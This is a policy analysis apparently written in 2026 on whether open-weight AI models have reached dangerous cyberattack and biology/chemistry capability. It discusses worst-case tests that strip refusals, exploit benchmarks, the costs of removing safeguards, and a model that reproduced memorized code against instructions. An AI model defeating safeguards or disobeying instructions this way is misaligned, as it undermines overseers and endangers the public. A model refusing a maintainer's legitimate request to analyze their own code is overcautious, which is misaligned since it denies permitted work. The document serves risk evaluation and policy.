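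In terms of the harm model, OpenAI was arguing that the uplift from a copy with its refusals removed and its abilities strengthened was low enough to make release acceptable even if refusals failed completely. The tests support this for novices in biology, but not by a large margin. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods and described o3 as close to the "High" threshold. It noted that o3 had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests (all but ProtocolQA). It is therefore only moderately reassuring that the copy was weaker than o3.

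The conclusion depended heavily on the laboratory tests. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap, and added TroubleshootingBench.

The argument about marginal risk also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the strengthened gpt-oss generally beat. OpenAI lacked strong evidence that gpt-oss would not advance the state of the art among open models until Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the evaluation. Slightly earlier, the same gpt-oss scores would have supported a weaker case for release.

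OpenAI did not strengthen the other open models or give most of them web search. The comparison therefore probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which made it a cautious estimate of what the release would add. It also left the worst case unknown for those other models, which people could already download. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study does not show how much gpt-oss added beyond what other open models could already do there.

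### What a worst-case test can miss

The result depends on the evaluator's skill and budget. OpenAI used the same training software as for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. A developer with less expertise might miss abilities that a better-equipped attacker would find, and then conclude that its model was safe. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their own evaluation may have fallen short. Their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were fairly simple, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

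The version of a model that scores highest on one test does not always score highest on another. PaperNotes reports that the copy with only its refusals removed scored 42.2% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 36.4% after OpenAI added web search and biology training. The test has only 101 questions, so the drop could be due to chance. An evaluator should still report the best score from any version, since an attacker could choose whichever version works best.

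METR also notes that its review did not cover people with more resources than the study's assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that substantially retrains a model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Ordinary users could download that version without paying for any of the training.

Later tools can make a model more capable without changing the model itself. Better agent software might reduce several weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in the cyber tests, such as losing track of time and dropping promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which software that divides work among several agents improved results. Developers therefore need to leave a margin for improvements that they cannot foresee and may never observe.

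Benchmarks are also imperfect substitutes for real attacks. OpenAI defines "High" in biology by how much a model helps a novice, but nobody in this study observed novices working with the model. A model could do well on written questions and still fail to guide someone through laboratory work. Low scores can be more informative. Wallace and colleagues argue that poor results in cyber exercises strongly suggest that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack on its own. But a score of zero on every simulated network doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding.

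Tests of a model's own abilities can also miss indirect harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. A developer could underestimate this risk even if it measured its model's biology and cyber skills perfectly.

Developers largely evaluate their own models. OpenAI chose the tests, trained the altered models, set the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it. It also invited outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations, and it adopted 11. METR made 17 of the 22, including six it considered urgent, and later judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. For example, the review led OpenAI to correct a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance.

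However, OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the scores but cannot tell whether OpenAI applied its own standard correctly.

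### Which developers publish such tests

Few developers appeared to remove refusals before testing their models in mid-2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from its Llama models but did not give its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a brief test of how often the model complied with requests involving crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As far as the researchers could tell, neither company had removed the refusals first. The researchers found no published safety evaluations from DeepSeek for R1 or its other models.

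The position for 2026 models is less clear. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, tested a version of that model with its refusals removed. Outsiders can run such tests on any open-weight model once they have the weights, so a developer's claims about an open-weight model are easier to check than claims about a closed one. But if outsiders get the weights only at release, their findings come too late to influence the decision to publish them.

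It is unclear whether Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have published worst-case tests of their own 2026 open-weight models, but Z.ai has endorsed such tests in principle in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

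## Have open-weight models reached dangerous capability in cyberattack?

Open-weight models have reached dangerous capability in at least one important skill, turning known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026, nearly matches Claude Mythos Preview at this. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April because it expected models with that skill to make serious cyberattacks much easier. It is harder to say whether cyber has passed the crossover, because the published tests use undefended targets and do not measure how much the models help real attackers.

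### What the two main tests measure

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is a way of misusing it, usually a piece of code. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, points out that an attacker must both find a vulnerability and build an exploit for it. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them.

*ExploitBench*, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model builds exploits. It gives the model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome, and records how far the model gets with each one. Crashing the program is an early stage. The last stage is a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. A model can therefore score well above zero without completing a full exploit.

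*The Last Ones* tests a longer attack, in which the model must complete 32 steps in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, starting from access that the testers provide. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The network has no active defenders or security software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also made sure that the attack can be completed.

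### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran both tests on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the leading US models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier. The exact ExploitBench scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

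| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. An open-weight model did the same about three months later, though much less reliably.

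The testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers cannot use those models without the safeguards, but anyone can now use Kimi K3's full capabilities. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot published the model's weights after the assessment.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, and CAISI had found the same for GLM-5.2. The safety gap in these cyber tests was therefore close to zero, as it had been for gpt-oss. Refusals are difficult to apply in cyber because defenders need much of the same work done, such as when a company hires testers to break into its network.

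The Decoder suggests a reason why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so those outputs would contain little about exploitation. If this explanation is right, the safeguards on closed models also slowed the spread of cyber skill to open ones. However, the explanation rests on an accusation, and Z.ai soon showed that a developer can build the skill by other means.

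### What Z.ai changed in GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and published the weights about two weeks later. The figures in the table are Z.ai's own, as reported in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 is a closed Anthropic model that came after Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
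|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known vulnerabilities) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 thus matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench agrees with the government testers' score, which makes Z.ai's other figures somewhat more credible. The ExploitGym results need more careful reading because, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release, Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model produces text, so "six hours" does not mean six hours of clock time.

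Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Cornelißen reports that the entire improvement came from post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai still called the cyber abilities "emergent" and said they had developed faster than it expected.

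GLM-5.2's weights were already public in June, so a team with enough computing power and expertise could have made a similar improvement by training them further. Testing GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed that potential. OpenAI's cyber training of gpt-oss, by contrast, had gained almost nothing. The difference might come from the base model, the amount of practice or the quality of the training, but the published results are not enough to tell which. Still, they show that a failed attempt to strengthen one model's cyber skills is weak evidence about the next model.

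### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench 410 times. Kumari reports that the model produced a full exploit in 50 runs (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. This difference could easily be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* puts Mythos Preview at 6% on that test and two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at zero.

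Anthropic also had researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 spent about a day finding previously unknown browser flaws and combining them into a working exploit, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit. That took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. These individual successes show what is possible but not how often such attempts succeed. The researchers were also professionals who could recognize a promising result, and a novice might have needed much more time or failed.

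Anthropic is a competitor, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company is considering a stock-market listing and may be losing customers to cheaper open-weight rivals. Yet its conclusions about capability broadly agree with CAISI's. On September 17, before Anthropic published, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. A model can also match Mythos Preview and still trail the current frontier. The leading US models in the July assessment achieved full exploits on about half of the ExploitBench tasks, far above the 14% that Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview, although the two sets of tests may have used different settings.

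The security firm Irregular separately tested GLM-5.3 as released by Z.ai. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once and refused none of them. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had done far better in similar but not identical tests. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports another result of 12 out of 12.

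Irregular also found that memorization may have inflated some scores. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorized from training had contributed to the answer. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this does not help with software that was not in its training data. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

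Memory could inflate ExploitBench scores too, since the test uses known flaws in widely published code. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory as well, so the scores may be more reliable for comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview than for predicting either model's success against unfamiliar targets. The previously unknown browser flaws that GLM-5.3 found for Anthropic are better evidence of its ability against unfamiliar targets, because it could not have memorized a published exploit for them.

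### How far open models trail closed ones

*Frontier lag* is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. To estimate it in cyber, AISI looks for an earlier closed model that performed about as well as a given open-weight model and counts the months between their releases. Its July study used simulated networks, such as The Last Ones, and 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could solve to those requiring more than ten years' experience.

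On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Within this range, open models seem to catch up faster on contained problems than on long attacks. Irregular's results fit this pattern, since the progress it saw in GLM-5.3 resembled what it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months earlier. AISI could not tell whether models stall in its networks because they lack the hacking skill for a particular step or because they lose track of what they are doing in long tasks. If they are losing track, better agent software or general training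 could shorten the lag without further cyber training.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, and it doesn't measure performance against an actively defended network. AISI also cautioned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

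GLM-5.3 reproduced much of the Mythos Preview jump in about four months, at least in exploit development. CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag behind US models, which combined several cyber tests, was also about four months. Kumari notes that some of the US models in that comparison were available only to vetted users. For someone whom a closed provider would turn away, an open-weight model may already be more capable than a closed model with its safeguards on.

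### When open models might reach OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels provide another way to date progress at the frontier. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and first placed one at "Critical", the level above, in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. Adding the lag between frontier and open-weight models to those dates gives a rough forecast of when open-weight models will reach each level.

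| Level | First closed model | With a lag of 4 to 7 months | With a lag of 6 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | February 2026 | June to September 2026 | August to December 2026 |
| Critical | September 2026 | January to April 2027 | March to July 2027 |

Some evidence supports the "High" row. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks in June, and GLM-5.3 went further in August. However, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the "High" label as a precaution, so matching that model does not prove that an open-weight model has the abilities the level describes.

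The "Critical" row is much less certain. OpenAI's levels are judgments about what a model could do in the world, while AISI's lag compares test scores, and an open-weight model could match a closed one on either measure without matching it on the other. The dates for the two closed models are also those of OpenAI's decisions. Another company's model might have had similar abilities sooner, which would bring the forecast forward. Irregular's results suggest a later date. In October GLM-5.3 still completed fewer than a quarter of the scenarios it faced, and if long attacks separate "Critical" from "High", the longer lag is the better guide. The forecast also assumes that some developer will publish the weights of such a model.

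### Evidence of real misuse

Criminals have shown interest in these models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) quoted Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, as saying that hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Four months later, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive use. Neither fact shows that anyone used the models in a successful attack, let alone one that would have failed without them.

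Attacks that use open-weight models are hard to document. When an attacker runs a model on their own machine, investigators may see only the intrusion, with no record of whether the attacker used a model, or which one. Providers of closed models can detect and report misuse, so a comparison of published cases would overstate how much closed models are misused relative to open ones. For the same reason, the number of documented attacks is a poor measure of uplift.

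### Has cyber passed the crossover?

In April, Anthropic judged that a model with Mythos Preview's abilities should go to trusted defenders first. Anyone can now download a model that performs about as well on the test most relevant to that judgment, which supports the argument that open-weight models have reached dangerous capability in cyberattack. Refusals add little protection, since GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks even before anyone altered it. Under the harm model described earlier, even casual misusers may therefore get close to the full uplift.

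The possible harm is also large. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion in harm a year. That estimate is fragile, but if GLM-5.3 added even 2% of that amount, the added harm would exceed their reference point of $1 billion. However, criminals can already use weaker models for much of the phishing and fraud included in the estimate, which reduces the harm GLM-5.3 would add.

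One reason to doubt the crossover is that none of the published network tests includes the people and software that watch for intruders at real companies. A model that completes an undefended network in one run out of ten might almost never get through a defended one. This argument is strongest for large organizations with good security. Many small businesses, schools and local authorities have defenses closer to those in The Last Ones, although an attacker would still need to get into the network first.

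Unreliability like that of gpt-oss is a bigger obstacle inside someone else's network than on a private copy of the software, where a 12% success rate mostly means paying for more attempts. The evidence of danger is therefore stronger for exploit development than for attacks that a model carries out entirely on its own. A skilled criminal group could use the model to develop exploits and carry out the rest of the attack itself.

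The expense of running GLM-5.3 may exclude some amateurs. Tom's Hardware calculates that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented processors would take about 11 days and cost $8,422. That assumes the processors produce one stream of text at a time, which is inefficient. AISI estimated that generating 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, would cost about $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Compressed copies need less hardware. Cornelißen estimates that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a moderately compressed version.

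Removing the refusals from the full model may also cost more than the $4,400 ITmedia reported, because Tom's Hardware gives that figure for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The cost would probably still be small for an organized criminal group.

Cornelißen argues that the release lowers the barrier to attack less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware could already pay $20 for access to a commercial model. This underrates the commercial provider's safeguards. As he acknowledges, nobody can cut off a user who runs the model privately.

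That freedom also helps defenders. Cornelißen describes an open-source maintainer who asked a commercial model to analyze a flaw in their own code and was refused. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. According to eWeek, Z.ai says it has identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so for now it may be somewhat more useful for repairing software than for attacking it.

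But finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a patch and they install it. GLM-5.3-Flash built its $20.40 exploit from flaws that were already public, and such attacks work against anyone who has not yet updated. Faster discovery could even harm organizations that update slowly, because attackers can use each published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Defenders therefore benefit most where security is already good.

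On balance, refusals no longer provide meaningful protection against cyber misuse of GLM-5.3, and a developer could not reasonably rely on them when deciding whether to publish such a model. That alone does not show that the remaining harm exceeds what society will tolerate, though it probably does, or is close to doing so, for poorly defended organizations. The published tests do not show whether it does for well-defended ones. Answering that would require testing these models against actively defended networks.

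## Have open-weight models reached dangerous capability in biology and chemistry?

Open-weight models may have reached dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, but the evidence is weaker than in cyber. The best ones beat human experts on written tests of practical virology and come close to closed models that their developers protect with extra safeguards. However, the largest laboratory trial with novices, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear benefit from AI. Whether refusals are still adequate depends heavily on how much risk of mass death people will accept.

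### How biology differs from cyber

Criminals attack computers every day, but biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim points out that few people want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have deep biological expertise. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* notes that terrorists in the years after 9/11 produced only crude weapons of low lethality.

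A single successful biological attack could be far worse than any cyberattack so far. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, divides the risk into six quantities. These include the number of people with the resources and intent to attack, their chances of technical and operational success, the chance that an outbreak becomes an epidemic, and the number of people it kills. In the harm model, *n* is small and *h* may be enormous.

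An attacker also needs materials, equipment and skill. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) that making a virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The attacker must then spread the agent while keeping it potent, which *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023) describes as a separate obstacle. Failure also sets an attacker back further than in exploit development, because a laboratory experiment can take days or weeks and use up materials that are hard to replace.

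Recovery is harder too. A software company can send a patch to every customer within hours, even if some install it late. In a pandemic, scientists have to identify the pathogen, then develop, test and manufacture a vaccine while the disease spreads.

### Does attack outpace defense?

Many experts fear that AI will help attackers sooner than it helps defenders. Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes the worry that someone could use AI to create a new pathogen before governments and industry have working systems to detect and stop it, and the hope that AI will become good enough to prevent such a disease or vaccinate against it.

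A stronger reply is that an attacker must complete every physical step, so defenders need to block only one, and they can do this without controlling the AI model. DNA suppliers can screen orders, and health authorities can look for unusual outbreaks. These measures work equally well against someone using a model whose refusal training has been removed, and some also protect against natural epidemics.

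This reply is more convincing about the long run than about 2026. Those defenses take time to build, while a developer can publish weights in an afternoon. Two US senators introduced a biosecurity bill in February 2026, which NTI's *AIxBio horizon scan spring 2026* (2026) called the most significant policy development in the field, but introducing a bill does not itself protect anyone. AI may also weaken some defenses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human expert on a set of SecureBio tests that includes getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening, even though it refused some of the screening tasks.

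### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They attempted five tasks, using a harmless virus, that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

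The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without their outer safety filters. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI appeared to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

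The models did worst on a task that involved analyzing DNA sequences and recommending materials. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice has few ways to spot such mistakes. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that written instructions do not.

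### What the trial can and cannot exclude

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable virologists. Hong and colleagues had planned for AI to raise completion of the core sequence from about 19% to 40%, but they saw no increase close to that size. Their combined estimate also makes an average benefit of more than 2.6-fold unlikely.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit because so few people completed the core sequence. It would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion, and only a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

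Even a much larger trial could miss an uplift that matters. In the worked example, refusals stopped being sufficient once the determined group's uplift reached about a tenth of a percentage point. Reliably detecting a rise of that size, from 6.6% to 6.7%, would take nearly a million people in each group, by a standard statistical calculation.

Applying the trial's ratio to real attackers does not settle the question either, because nobody knows their chance of success without AI, and the trial was not designed to measure it. If that chance were 0.1%, multiplying it by the central estimate of 1.42 would add about 0.04 percentage points, which is below the example's crossover. Multiplying it by 2.62, the top of the interval, would add 0.16 points, which is above the crossover. If the chance were 1%, even the central estimate would add enough to exceed the crossover.

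The laboratory setting probably made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker may have more training than the participants and work for longer than eight weeks.

Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the weaknesses that held participants back. They also caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best evidence about people in laboratories comes from models more than a year behind the current ones.

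### The levels closed developers use

Closed developers acted before there was proof that novices could succeed. OpenAI began applying its "High" level in biology and chemistry in July 2025 as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

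Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. As of September 2026, it considered its models to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The trial does not show that these precautions were mistaken. The companies had said they could not rule out serious uplift, and the trial does not rule it out either, because it might have missed a doubling of the odds. But reaching "High" or CB-1 does not prove that a model would enable an attack.

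Developers of closed models can respond to these levels with safeguards that open-weight models lack. If an open-weight model is as capable as a closed model at "High" or CB-1, the same precautionary reasoning would require a safeguard that still works after the weights are released.

### How far open-weight models trail in biology

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers similar skills for pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies another AI model, gives several open-weight models' scores on both tests. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published after the models were trained. Models attempt the tasks first from memory and then with data and analysis tools.

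| Test | Human experts | Leading open-weight models | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | about 21% | DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, Kimi K3 50.5% | GPT-5.5 52.0% |
| Human pathogens | below 48% | GLM-5.2 60.7%, Kimi K3 60%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60% | GPT-5.5 64.7% |
| Biomedical studies, from memory | not given | GLM-5.3 26.7%, MiMo V2.6 Pro 26.7% | GPT-6 Astra 50.7% |
| Biomedical studies, with data and tools | not given | GLM-5.3 81.3% | GPT-6 Astra 94.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.7% |

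On the virology test, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from the same month, April 2026. On the pathogen test, open-weight models were about four points behind GPT-5.5. These small gaps are somewhat uncertain because SecureBio ran the GPT-5.5 tests itself and may have used different settings. Hindustan Times reports virology test scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, higher than SecureBio measured for GPT-5.5, but different settings may also explain that difference.

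The gap is wider on research tasks. In *BioStudyBench*, open-weight models passed an average of 70% of tasks with data and tools, compared with 89% for closed models. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 did better than one of the four closed models, GPT-6 Luna. *BioAgent Bench* (January 2026), a test of data analysis in biology, found that the strongest open-weight models often built workable analyses but produced the final result less often than closed models. As in cybersecurity, open-weight models seem to catch up faster on self-contained questions than on long tasks.

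None of this evidence gives a precise lag in months for biology. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag for that model across all subjects combined. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four months for the best open-weight models, also across subjects. The virology scores suggest a shorter lag than either estimate, while the research task results are consistent with both.

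Refusals probably have little effect on the virology scores, because the test leaves out openly hazardous questions. GPT-5.5 refused none of the test's questions. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to the knowledge available from a model whose refusal training has been removed, but not to what a user could do with that knowledge.

How often unaltered open-weight models refuse depends greatly on the request. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scored developers on direct requests for chemical or biological harm. Z.ai scored 95.3 out of 100, about the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, while DeepSeek scored 50.5 and Mistral 18.8. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models on biology prompts they should decline from the general public, and found a spread of more than 90 percentage points. The Next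 Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI.

### Chemistry is less well tested

Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so one attack is likely to do less harm than an epidemic. A small chance of a successful attack is therefore easier to tolerate than in biology. But chemical attacks need different materials and equipment from biological ones, so a model's biology scores are weak evidence of how much it would help with a chemical attack.

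Developers and evaluators often assess biology and chemistry together. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, osint4cbrne's commentary on a report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argues that using biology as a stand-in leaves chemical risks undertested. A combined safety level could miss a model that is improving quickly at chemistry but slowly at biology. There is no chemical equivalent of the novice trial to show whether this has happened. The evidence that open-weight models are dangerous is therefore weaker for chemistry, mainly because fewer people have looked for it.

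### From test scores to an attack

People often get much less out of a model than its test scores suggest. According to Hindustan Times, a Scale AI study found that novices using AI scored 28% on the virology test, well below what leading models score alone. Written questions also don't test whether someone can obtain materials, keep cells alive or avoid attracting attention.

Research on planning and technical guidance has produced mixed results. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two studies from RAND, a US think tank. The 2024 study found no significant improvement in planning a biological attack with AI, while the December 2025 study concluded that models could guide users through technical steps in developing biological weapons. The later study does not refute the earlier one, because they used different methods and measured different outcomes. The newer models may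 also have been more capable.

Trained people may gain more than novices, because they can recognize a wrong answer and act on a good one. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents could let experts test many more designs. Agents can also operate specialized biological software. A summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high misuse potential, and that more than 60% of those are fully open source. An open-weight model with its refusal training removed could help someone use such tools.

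Much of the documented terrorist use of AI involves conventional weapons and tactics. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, who said AI had helped them with bombs, tactics and captured weapons. These cases show that violent groups will use AI when it is useful to them, but not that AI has given any group a biological weapon.

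Stephen Casper and colleagues examine how this might change in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. They look at how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and end with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major one. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026).

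Casper expects the model behind such an attack to be either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. An attack that depended on a well-safeguarded closed model would count against this prediction. But the prediction is hard to test because it covers every open-weight model and many closed ones, and because investigators might not be able to identify the model, as with cyberattacks. His forecast that an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 is easier to check.

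He is less certain about biology and chemistry than about cyber, because there is less open research and there have been no major incidents. He cites an attack in India in which someone had consulted AI models about making toxic substances such as ricin. This is evidence of interest and some capability, but it does not show how much the models helped.

### Are refusals still adequate?

Refusals are no longer adequate for the most capable open-weight models under the precautionary standard that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their own models. These open-weight models are close enough to closed ones on biology tests that a developer could not confidently rule out serious uplift. Nobody has yet shown refusals to be inadequate under a standard that requires proof of uplift in the laboratory. A determined person can get a copy of a model without refusals, so if the risk is currently tolerable,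 that is mainly because few people attempt biological or chemical attacks and the physical work is hard.

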